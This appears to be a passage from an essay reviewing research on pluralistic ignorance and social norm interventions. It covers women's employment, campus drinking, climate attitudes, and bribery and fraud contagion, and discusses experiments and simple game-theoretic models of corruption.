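Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, looked for such objections among 477 students at a university in Riyadh. Like the husbands, the students overwhelmingly thought women should be allowed to work outside the home and underestimated how many others agreed. But 86 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women also agreed family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and most thought a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. The students guessed these opinions fairly accurately, so a poll about mothers would only have confirmed that others shared their doubts.

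In the last of three surveys, a randomly chosen group of students learned how much others supported women's work. This had no effect on most of their related opinions and made one of those opinions less favorable to working mothers. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that people who lose one reason for a view may rely more on another. They also cite a review by Bursztyn and Yang, who found that correcting misperceptions typically has larger effects immediately than later.

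*Norms Behind Closed Doors* (2026) describes a similar trial with 1,732 couples in Bogotá who had young children. Nearly everyone supported working mothers, but both men and women underestimated how many others did, especially fathers. Telling them about local attitudes reduced the error and left their own attitudes unchanged, so any effect on their choices probably came from what they thought others believed. Men became 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife first for a scarce career opportunity. Women's choices hardly changed, although they reported searching harder for work. The effects were concentrated among women already active in the labor market.

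Knowing that others approve may not be enough, as McCullough, McGavock and colleagues (2022) found in *Experimental Effects of Updating Husbands’ Beliefs on Participation in Women’s Household Work*. In rural Ethiopia, they asked men in 60 village savings groups whether it was acceptable for a man to do three household tasks, and how many of the others would say so. They then told a randomly chosen half of the men the results. Over the next week, they asked the men's wives which tasks their husbands had done.

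| | Firewood | Childcare | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who found it acceptable | 91% | 95% | 89% |
| Average guess about the others | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| Men who had done it in the week before the study | 2% | 12% | under 1% |
| Effect of the news on doing it (percentage points) | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Effect among men who had guessed too low | +11 | −2 | −1 |

The 11-point increase in collecting firewood is the only effect here that is clearly distinguishable from chance. The laundry figures are more striking, and pluralistic ignorance can't explain them. Most men thought it was acceptable for a man to wash clothes, and on average they expected 85 percent of the others to agree, yet almost none of them washed any. Perhaps the men gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or perhaps they approved of other men doing laundry but preferred not to do it themselves.

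### Drinking, health and climate

Campus drinking programs have used this kind of information for decades because students overestimate how much others drink. Some programs put the true figures on posters, while others tell each student how their drinking compares with other people's. Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues (2015) reviewed the trials in *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*. Four or more months later, students who had received the information drank only slightly less than those who hadn't, and the reviewers concluded that any effects on drinking were too small to matter for policy.

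*New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a blog post by advocates of the approach, objected that an earlier version of the review included only three studies of campus-wide marketing campaigns. The objection is fair if such campaigns work differently from individual feedback, but it doesn't strengthen the case for individual feedback.

The evidence on health messages in general is no better. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 trials with 85,759 participants, covering diet, vaccination, drinking and other behavior. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations, so the typical person who received a message did better than about 56 percent of those who didn't. But small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the estimate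 to 0.01, which is practically zero.

This counts against norm messages, but it doesn't directly test Bicchieri's theory. In 79 of the 89 trials, the message described only what other people did, not what they approved of. A student who learns that others drink less than she thought still doesn't know whether they approve of drinking. Few of the trials checked whether the message had changed anyone's beliefs, so the messages may have failed because people ignored them or because people believed them and didn't care.

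One trial, a statewide media campaign that lasted 15 months, did far better than most, with an effect on drinking of about one standard deviation. Many of the others sent a single message or letter. One success among 89 trials may be a fluke, but the campaign was also unusual because people could see that everyone around them was getting the same message.

*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average error ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers told a random half of those who held this belief how common it was.

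The message had no detectable effect on people's willingness to change how they lived, their support for government action, or their confidence that their country could make a difference. They became very slightly more willing to express their opinion to strangers (by 0.05 standard deviations), but this may have been chance.

In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, Geiger and colleagues checked whether people had taken in the message. Those who had just read it guessed on average that 73 percent of Brazilians shared their view, compared with 64 percent among those who hadn't. The message raised people's estimates but left them 15 points below the true figure of 88 percent.

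Even fully correcting people's beliefs might not have changed much. Someone who keeps driving to work probably does so because it is convenient, not because she thinks her neighbors would condemn her for taking the bus. Fear of disapproval is a more likely reason for keeping quiet about climate change, and willingness to speak was the only outcome that showed any sign of change. The Saudi husbands, by contrast, were making a decision that their neighbors would notice and might hold against them.

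### How a message can backfire

Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) warn in *Nudging with Care* that telling people how common a bad practice is can strengthen it, even if they dislike it. This follows from the kind of naive inference that sustains an unpopular norm. If a student assumes that everyone who drinks heavily enjoys it, learning from a poster that most students drink heavily will give her more reason to think they enjoy it. A poster about an unpopular norm should therefore report what people think of the norm.

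Accurate information about what others do can also lead people who are already doing well to do worse. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a study by Schultz and colleagues, who told households how their electricity use compared with their neighbors'. Those who used more than average cut back, but those who used less than average started using more. Kuang, Delea and colleagues call this the boomerang effect in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?* (2020). Adding a smiling face to the low users' reports to show approval kept their consumption low.

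A message about what people *should* do has a different weakness, because it implies that many don't do it. In India, about 25 percent of teachers are absent on a given day. Bicchieri and Dimant argue that a reminder to turn up may make a teacher think absence is normal, and that telling her 75 percent of her colleagues are at work would be better.

The message also has to be about people the audience takes into account. In their work on sanitation in India, Bicchieri and her colleagues were surprised to find that people considered family and close friends when deciding what to do, but not neighbors, so news about the neighbors would have had little effect. People must also trust the source. If a company announces that its staff secretly dislike working late, employees may suspect it has its own reasons for saying so. The Brazilians' guesses suggest that people discount even a figure they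 have no particular reason to doubt.

People also tend to believe what suits them. In an experiment by Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger, participants judged whether most people in an earlier session had lied. They then rolled a die in private and reported the result, and could gain by lying about it. Of those who knew about the die when they made their judgment, 63 percent thought that most people in the earlier session had lied, compared with 47 percent of those who didn't know. Knowing about the die caused no such shift when participants judged whether most people *approved* of lying.

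Bicchieri and Dimant explain this by what people infer from learning what others do and what others approve of. If most people lie, they can't mind it very much, so believing that most people lie makes lying more comfortable. But people who disapprove of lying may still lie, so someone who wants to lie has less need to misjudge what others approve of.

This makes information about opinions harder to distort, but not always more influential. When Bicchieri and Xiao gave people conflicting information about what others did and what others thought was right, the information about behavior had more influence. With an unpopular norm, the two always conflict, so a poll showing that students would rather drink less may have less influence than the drinking they see every weekend.

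The poll may do better here because students who dislike drinking have a selfish reason to prefer the good news, whereas the bad news gave Bicchieri and Xiao's participants an excuse not to do something costly.

### Knowing that others know

Suppose every student gets a private letter saying that most of them would rather drink less. A student who believes it, but doesn't know that the others got one too, will expect them to go on thinking that everybody loves drinking. They may keep drinking and mocking anyone who orders soda, so she has little reason to stop. If someone reads the letter aloud to the whole class, she knows that the others have heard it, and they know that she has. What the letter says is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

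Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, models the difference. People are trying to work out what is appropriate, for example how many drinks are acceptable on a night out. They share a starting guess, μ, and each has a private hunch, *y*. Then

her own view = (1 − *k*)μ + *ky*

her guess about the others' average view = (1 − *k*)μ + *k* × her own view

where *k* is the weight that people give their hunches. Her guess about the others is closer to the starting point than her own view is, because she knows that they also start from there and doesn't know their hunches.

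Suppose that the starting guess is six drinks, *k* is 1/2, and a student's hunch is two. She thinks four drinks are acceptable and expects the others to say five. She then sees a survey from which she can infer that the hunches of eight earlier students also averaged two. Combining this with the starting guess and her own hunch, she lowers her view to 2.4. If she alone has seen the survey, she expects the others to remain halfway between the starting guess and their own hunches, so her guess about them falls by 0.8 drinks, to about 4.2. If everyone saw it together, she expects them to have changed their minds as she did, so her guess about them falls by 2.6 drinks, to about 2.4.

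In Lin's model, people learn from each other what is right, whereas Bicchieri's students already know what they like. A public announcement could still affect the students in much the same way, because each would learn from it that the others no longer have to pretend.

The Saudi trial suggests that common knowledge isn't always necessary. Each man saw the chart on his own phone, and half of the men in the study saw nothing, so he couldn't assume that his neighbors had learned what he had. Many men changed their choice anyway. If a man worries about what his neighbors privately think of him, learning their private opinions is enough. If he expects them to punish him publicly so that they look sincere, he also needs to know what they believe about each other, because the punishment depends on those beliefs.

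People in a true trap need to know what the others will do. Bicchieri and Dimant cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, on September 3, 1967, as an example of a coordinated change in expectations. The office workers might likewise do better to agree on a day when everyone leaves on time.

None of these field trials compared delivering the same news privately with delivering it publicly. A researcher could test this by sending the poll results to each worker in some offices and reading them aloud at a staff meeting in others. If the results had the same effect either way, the workers had probably just misjudged what the others wanted. If only the meeting had an effect, each worker also needed to know that the others had heard the results.

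## Bribery, fraud and other unethical practices within groups

If a manager pays bribes because he thinks his colleagues approve, he might stop when he learns that most of them hate paying. He probably won't stop if he pays because a competitor would otherwise win the contract.

Bicchieri and Fukui stress that people misjudge how far others approve of a practice. They write that wherever corruption is endemic, bribing officials to win lucrative contracts is the norm, although many people dislike it and it can be very wasteful.

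### The reluctant briber

Bicchieri takes her evidence from Italy's "Bribesville" scandal. It began in February 1992, when police in Milan arrested Mario Chiesa, the head of a public hospice. Within a couple of years, the investigations had reached six former prime ministers, more than 500 members of parliament and several thousand officials. According to Bicchieri, the prosecutions showed that people involved in corrupt deals often didn't endorse the norms they were following.

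People facing prosecution have a reason to say that they never approved. Even a businessman who did hate paying may have hated only the expense, and may have known that others hated it too. To show pluralistic ignorance, a researcher would need to know what the defendants believed about each other before the arrests.

Bicchieri also uses a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman to set out a reluctant briber's other options, which are to leave, object, or come to accept the practice. Few firms can move to another country. A firm that objects or stops paying bribes can expect to be the only one to do so and to lose future contracts.

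Bribery is easier to come to accept because there are arguments for it. *Corruption Cycles* (Bicchieri and Duffy, 1997) describes a school of scholars who thought that corruption could speed up slow procedures and bypass inefficient regulations. A manager can also call a bribe something else. Bicchieri points out that people may see the same exchange as a purchase, a gift or a bribe, and that this affects how they think they should behave. According to Transparency International's *Reminder to Italy*, the former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi described bribes abroad as "paying a commission" on television after the arrest of a defense company's former chief executive, and explained that "those are the rules in that country". Italian law forbids such payments to officials in any country.

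Bicchieri's general remedy for unpopular norms is credible public information, such as an opinion poll. She says reluctant bribers stay silent partly because they could lose contracts, and such information wouldn't protect a firm from that loss.

### Why misconduct spreads

When one person's misconduct leads a colleague to do the same, there are at least four possible reasons:

- **It looks safe or profitable.** An accountant sees colleagues inflate the sales figures for years without getting into trouble, and infers that the auditors don't look closely.
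- **Colleagues seem to approve.** A new employee sees everyone pad their expenses and concludes that nobody minds.
- **Honesty is a handicap.** A salesman who tells the truth about a product sells less of it than the colleagues who lie, whatever any of them thinks about lying.
- **Someone insists on it or teaches it.** A boss demands better numbers and an older colleague shows the newcomer how to produce them.

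Only the accountant and the new employee are learning from others' choices, and both could be wrong. The salesman would still have his problem even if he knew everything about his colleagues, and so would the new employee if the boss really will fire him.

In *Learning from the Behavior of Others*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1998) argue that the theory of informational cascades has much to offer the study of crime. Their model fits the accountant best, because he is unsure how closely the auditors look, which is a fact that is the same for everyone. He is in a cascade if he would inflate the figures even after a private warning that the auditors had become strict. Bicchieri's version fits the employee with the padded expenses, who is unsure what her colleagues think.

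### Two firms and one contract

Merdes objects that bribery may need neither explanation, because it may simply be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 10 to the winner. Each can pay the official a bribe of 3 in advance. If only one pays, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance. The first column of numbers in the table shows what a firm can expect to earn, and each of the other two shows the result of changing one assumption.

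| What happens | Basic game | A lone briber stands out | The official pads the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm pays | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both firms pay | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Only this firm pays | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Only the rival pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic game, a firm gains 2 by paying a bribe, whatever its rival does. A manager who hates bribery will still pay unless avoiding it is worth more than 2 to him, and knowing what everyone else in the industry privately thinks would not change his decision.

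So Merdes is right about this case. Bicchieri's own theory supports the objection, because she thinks social norms typically arise to restrain people where private and collective interests conflict. These firms would start paying bribes without a norm, and would need one to stop.

The second version adds a risk of fines. A firm that bribes alone attracts attention and expects to lose 4 in fines, but if both firms bribe, each expects to lose only 1. A firm should now bribe only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If each manager is 80 percent sure that the other will bribe, both bribe, even if both hate it. If each manager learns how much the other hates it and lowers that estimate to 50 percent, both stop. Bicchieri and Fukui's explanation works in this version because a mistaken belief about the rival keeps the bribes going.

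The third version draws on Bicchieri's remark that public contracts cost much more in a corrupt system, which gives many firms at least a short-term reason to preserve it. Suppose the official adds 8 to the price of any contract awarded for a bribe. The two firms then do better if both pay bribes than if neither does. Bribery is therefore not an unpopular norm among those who follow it, though taxpayers may detest it.

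Merdes notes an awkward implication of explaining misconduct by pluralistic ignorance. What seem to be ethical problems would really be failures of collective judgment, and better judgment would solve them. This may be true of two firms that are each waiting for the other to stop, but not of firms that are sharing the public's money, because they understand their situation quite well.

### Sudden change without any mistake

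Because firms usually compete more than once, their beliefs about rivals can matter even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evolution and Revolution*, Bicchieri and Rovelli (1995) modeled corruption as a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between randomly matched players. Most players adapt to whichever strategy has the higher payoff, but a few are always conditionally honest when they meet someone new, meaning they are willing to be honest as long as the other player is. Corruption also imposes small costs on society that accumulate. Bicchieri and Rovelli show that these growing costs and the few honest players are together enough to bring the system to a critical point, after which a small disturbance can make everyone honest.

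The two firms can illustrate the idea with simpler mathematics than Bicchieri and Rovelli's. Suppose that firms, once matched, compete for ten contracts on average. A firm can bribe every time, or it can stay honest until its rival bribes and then bribe from the next contract on. Suppose also that the cost of corruption grows because the bribe gets larger.

With a bribe of 3, two conditionally honest firms can expect to earn 50 each, while two bribers can expect 20 each. If a conditionally honest firm meets a briber, it loses the first contract and ends up with 18, while the briber gets 25. A firm that chooses conditional honesty over bribery therefore risks losing 2 for the chance to gain 25, so the choice can be worthwhile even if it thinks its rival will probably bribe.

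| Size of the bribe | Share of conditionally honest rivals that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 44% |
| 2 | more than 17% |
| 3 | more than 7% |
| 4 | more than 3% |

If 5 percent of firms are conditionally honest on principle, all the others do best to bribe until the bribe reaches about 3.45. Just above that level, honesty is more profitable, and each firm that switches makes it more profitable for the rest. Bribery then collapses all at once, even though no firm had misjudged the others. The rapid fall of Italy's old parties after 1992 is therefore not much evidence that the bribers had been misjudging each other.

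When the bribe is 3, firms that think only 2 percent of their rivals would be honest will keep bribing, even if the true figure is 10 percent and honesty would be more profitable. Merdes's objection is strongest when firms meet only once or are sure what their rivals will do.

Bicchieri and Duffy also explain how corruption starts. In their model, a newly elected politician faces a severe penalty for taking bribes, but the penalty shrinks over time. Eventually it is low enough that all politicians become corrupt together. Bicchieri and Duffy call this a cascade, but it isn't an informational cascade, since all the players know each other's incentives and nobody learns anything from what the others do.

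They divide the excess price of a corrupt contract into the politician's bribe and the contractor's mark-up. In their model, the politicians and contractors, of whom there are equal numbers, share the total cost equally. For politicians to gain from general corruption, the condition is

bribe > mark-up + 2 × penalty

Suppose the bribe is 6 and the mark-up is 4. If everyone is corrupt, each player's share of the cost is 5. Compared with general honesty, each politician is then 1 better off, before any penalty, and each contractor is 1 worse off. A contractor who refuses alone does even worse, because he loses the mark-up of 4 and still bears nearly all of his share of the cost. These contractors are trapped, unlike the firms in the padded-price example, where other people paid.

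In this model, corruption ends when politicians run out of resources to buy votes. They build up those resources in honest times, so Bicchieri and Duffy predict that a longer period of honest government will lead to a longer period of corruption. This prediction is at least testable, and it does not depend on how well people know each other's opinions.

### Learning that misconduct is safe

In the original cascade model, people see what others choose but not how those choices turn out. Someone who watches colleagues cheat often also sees whether they get away with it, which is better evidence than the choice alone.

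Suppose an accountant thinks the auditors are equally likely to be strict or lax. Strict auditors catch 10 percent of cheats each year and lax ones catch 2 percent. If he sees ten colleagues cheat for a year and none is caught, the odds that the auditors are lax rise to about 2.3 to 1. Seeing one colleague caught multiplies the odds that they are strict by 5, and 19 colleagues would have to cheat for a year without being caught to outweigh that. If people are cheating because it looks safe, a few visible punishments should therefore have a large effect.

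Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, examined 2,376 cases between 1997 and 2008 in which American companies announced that they had to correct earlier accounts. Other companies in the same industry or area became more likely to start manipulating their own earnings after such an announcement, unless the regulator took action against the first company or its shareholders sued.

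This fits the idea that managers learn from the announcements how much they can get away with. It fits less well with the idea that they learn what other managers approve of, since a shareholder lawsuit is little evidence of that. Competition could still have played a part, because rivals feel less pressure to keep up with a company that has been punished. The punished companies also weren't chosen at random. Regulators may go after the most blatant frauds, which other companies would be least inclined to copy anyway.

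*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) better separates cause from coincidence by studying American financial advisers whose firms merged. A merger brings different new coworkers to different branches of the same firm, so the researchers could compare advisers with the same management but different new coworkers. They counted a customer's complaint as misconduct if it led to a settlement of at least $10,000 or a lost arbitration case. Advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers included someone with a history of it. The effect was stronger between advisers of the same ethnicity.

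Dimmock and colleagues estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases on average. This total assumes that each case causes 0.37 more, each of those causes 0.37 more, and so on.

This is strong evidence that misconduct spreads between coworkers, but it doesn't establish why. The new coworkers had been caught and still had jobs, so an adviser could have learned from them that the consequences were bearable. He could also have learned how to commit misconduct, or decided that people like him didn't mind it. The ethnicity result suggests that advisers were influenced most by people they talked to or identified with, which is compatible with all three explanations. Since customers' complaints reveal only part of the misconduct, advisers may also have learned from each other which customers would complain.

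*Incentives for Collective Deviance* (2016) reports two experiments in which 396 and 263 university students imagined committing an offense with varying numbers of other people. The larger the group, the less they expected to be punished, and the milder they expected several of the social consequences to be. They also expected more of two kinds of reward. A larger group therefore made the offense seem both safer and more acceptable, and recording only whether people joined in would not show which of these influenced them. Because the offenses were imagined, the results may not hold for real ones.

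Such expectations may be correct. If the police can arrest only one looter, a looter in a crowd of 50 is safer than one acting alone. This makes the crowd harder to disperse than a cascade, because each new member adds real protection and not just apparent evidence.

### Learning what others will tolerate

In *Declining Moral Standards and the Role of Law*, Mialon models people who infer the public standard of morality from how others act. The standard can fall quickly even if most people hold strong moral values, because they learn imperfectly from each other's behavior. In the model, law slows the decline by making people depend less on what they see others do, and strong morals make law enforcement more effective.

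*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* summarizes a good deal of laboratory and field evidence that people who see someone break a norm become more likely to break it themselves. The examples include tax evasion, unfair sharing and slacking at work. Seeing one norm broken sometimes also makes people more likely to break a different one. In a 2008 Dutch experiment, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg left an envelope with a visible five-euro note sticking out of a mailbox. Thirteen percent of passersby took it when the mailbox was clean, and 27 percent when it was covered in graffiti.

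People who see graffiti may infer that nobody cares about it or that nobody is watching. The "broken windows" theory of crime relies on the second inference, that potential criminals who see small offenses left uncorrected will conclude that enforcement is lax. An experiment on how people learn what others approve of therefore has to hold the apparent risk of being caught constant.

Gulino and Masera came closer to doing this in Italian supermarkets, where customers scanned their own shopping and could cheat by scanning cheaper items. As the American Economic Association reports, they used audits of nearly 300,000 checkouts to compare cities that had just had a well-publicized local corruption scandal with cities that hadn't. People exposed to the news were more likely to steal. Shoppers can't learn from a politician's disgrace how often the store checks their carts, and they don't have to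 steal groceries to keep up with other customers. They may have concluded that standards were lower than they had thought, or they may just have been angry and felt entitled to something back.

The most elegant test is also the least trustworthy. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), Gino, Ayal and Ariely had students at Carnegie Mellon University solve number puzzles for money. Students whose answers the experimenters checked solved about 7 of the 20 puzzles. Those who could shred their work claimed about 12. In some sessions, an actor stood up after a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full payment. If he looked like a fellow student, the others claimed about 15. If he wore a T-shirt from the rival University of Pittsburgh, they claimed only about 9.

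The actor went unpunished in both cases, so students who were learning only about the risk should have reacted the same way to both. Their different reactions suggest that they were learning what people like them did, or distancing themselves from a rival.

However, Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other studies, which Gino denies. In 2021, a journal had retracted a paper on honesty by Gino, Ariely and others because it contained fabricated data. Ariely denies fabricating the data. Neither case concerned the T-shirt experiment. But 25 laboratories repeated a different experiment by Ariely and colleagues that used similar puzzles, and they couldn't reproduce its main result. That experiment had found that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. The T-shirt experiment's result is best treated as a hypothesis until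 independent researchers reproduce it.

These studies all concern how people react to misconduct they have seen or heard about. Bicchieri and Fukui's account also requires people to be wrong about what their colleagues think. Halbesleben, Buckley and Sauer (2004) looked for this error among attorneys and students, and found that both groups considered themselves more ethical than their peers. Not everyone can be right about that, so the result may reflect pluralistic ignorance, but it may also reflect self-flattery, like people's tendency to think they drive better than average. If the attorneys were only overrating themselves, they could have been right about each other.

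The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who cheats has a reason to believe that everybody does it, as people did in the die-rolling experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues. A survey finding that cheaters expect more cheating from others therefore doesn't show that this expectation made them cheat. Researchers have to change what people expect to show that.

In *Social Norms of Corruption in the Field*, Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2019) put up posters in a South African town with the message that fewer people were paying bribes. They also invited residents into a mobile laboratory to play a game in which they could offer a bribe. While the posters were up, people thought bribery was less common and bribed less in the game. The researchers compared different periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes in the town could explain the results. The players also knew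 they were in a study.

In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2022) gave different anti-corruption messages to randomly chosen groups among about 2,400 people in Lagos, Nigeria, and then had participants play a bribery game. The messages generally didn't reduce bribery, and some increased it, apparently because they reminded people how widespread corruption was.

Neither study isolates the effect of perceived approval. Learning that fewer people pay bribes may make bribery look less acceptable, but it may also make bribery look riskier or make an honest person feel less at a disadvantage. A poster that reported only what people thought of bribery would test Bicchieri and Fukui's explanation more directly.

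### Orders, targets and lessons

Some employees misbehave because a superior makes them. In 2016, American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo and made it compensate customers after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. An employee in this position knows her target and what happens to people who miss it, so she doesn't need to infer anything from her colleagues' behavior.

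Members of a group may also press each other to misbehave because one member's restraint would hurt them all. Bicchieri suggests this about gang violence, since a member who won't fight damages the gang's reputation for toughness. The other members therefore have a real interest in punishing him, unlike people who punish only to look sincere. A sales team that shares a bonus may have a similar interest in silencing its one honest member.

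Discussion doesn't always help a group, although much of the theory of pluralistic ignorance might suggest it would. Bicchieri describes an experiment in which a group openly discussed a game before playing it. One member, who had just taken an economics course, recognized the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma and persuaded everyone else to act selfishly, which left them all worse off.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

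Publishing people's private opinions should work best where they have misjudged each other's views and trust the source. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Cristina Bicchieri on Social Norms and the Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri says a message usually works better if it comes from someone in the audience's own environment. If a company's staff privately dislike cheating customers, the company might therefore learn more and convince more people by having an outside body survey the staff and respected colleagues present the results.

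Safe ways of reporting misconduct help with the same problem, because the silence of people who object misleads everyone else. They matter even more when a boss is ordering the misconduct. The report must then go to someone above the boss or outside the boss's control, and the company must also change the targets, or the next boss will give the same orders.

If people think misconduct is safe, telling them that their colleagues dislike it doesn't address that belief. They need to see offenders punished. Reporting an offense without the punishment could encourage more misconduct, since it adds to the evidence that others are doing it. The Italian scandals suggest that even news of people being caught can encourage dishonesty elsewhere.

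Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues that supports this concern. Players could contribute money to a common fund, and a leader could punish those who didn't, but players could also bribe the leader. When leaders had little power to punish and the fund produced little, full transparency about what people did had no effect. Partial transparency lowered contributions further than bribery alone had. Transparency may not help much if people can't act on what they learn.

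Enforcement also helps honest firms that would otherwise lose business, provided it covers their rivals. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (2026) notes that countries have differed widely in how well they enforce their commitments against foreign bribery, and that the United States has done most of the enforcing. If only one of the two firms in the basic game comes from a country that enforces its law, with an expected fine of 3, that firm stops bribing because the fine is larger than the 2 it gains from paying. Its rival keeps bribing and wins every contract. The official still gets a bribe, and the law-abiding firm's earnings fall from 2 to 0.

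The same paper cites research showing that people are more likely to engage in corruption if they expect others to do so. Uneven enforcement could therefore do harm beyond the lost contracts, by convincing managers that everyone abroad is corrupt. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which the United States passed in 2023, targets the recipients of bribes by making it a crime for foreign officials to demand or accept them from American companies. If the law worked, it would protect a firm wherever its competitors came from, at least when the official also dealt with Americans.

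Firms can also promise each other not to pay bribes, but whether they keep the promise depends on which game they are in. If a lone briber stands out, paying alone earns 3 and honesty earns 5, so neither firm has a reason to break the promise if each expects the other to keep it. In the basic game, each firm gains 2 by breaking the promise, so it needs a penalty, such as a deposit of more than 2 that a proven briber forfeits. If the official pads the price, the firms don't want to make the promise at all.

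In that last case, somebody outside the group has to act, and exposing the corruption doesn't guarantee that they will. Bicchieri and Duffy describe a small experiment from 1977 in which students chose between candidates, one of them corrupt. None voted for the corrupt candidate when they knew nothing about his policies. When they also learned his position on the Vietnam War, the probability of their voting for him rose to 44 percent.
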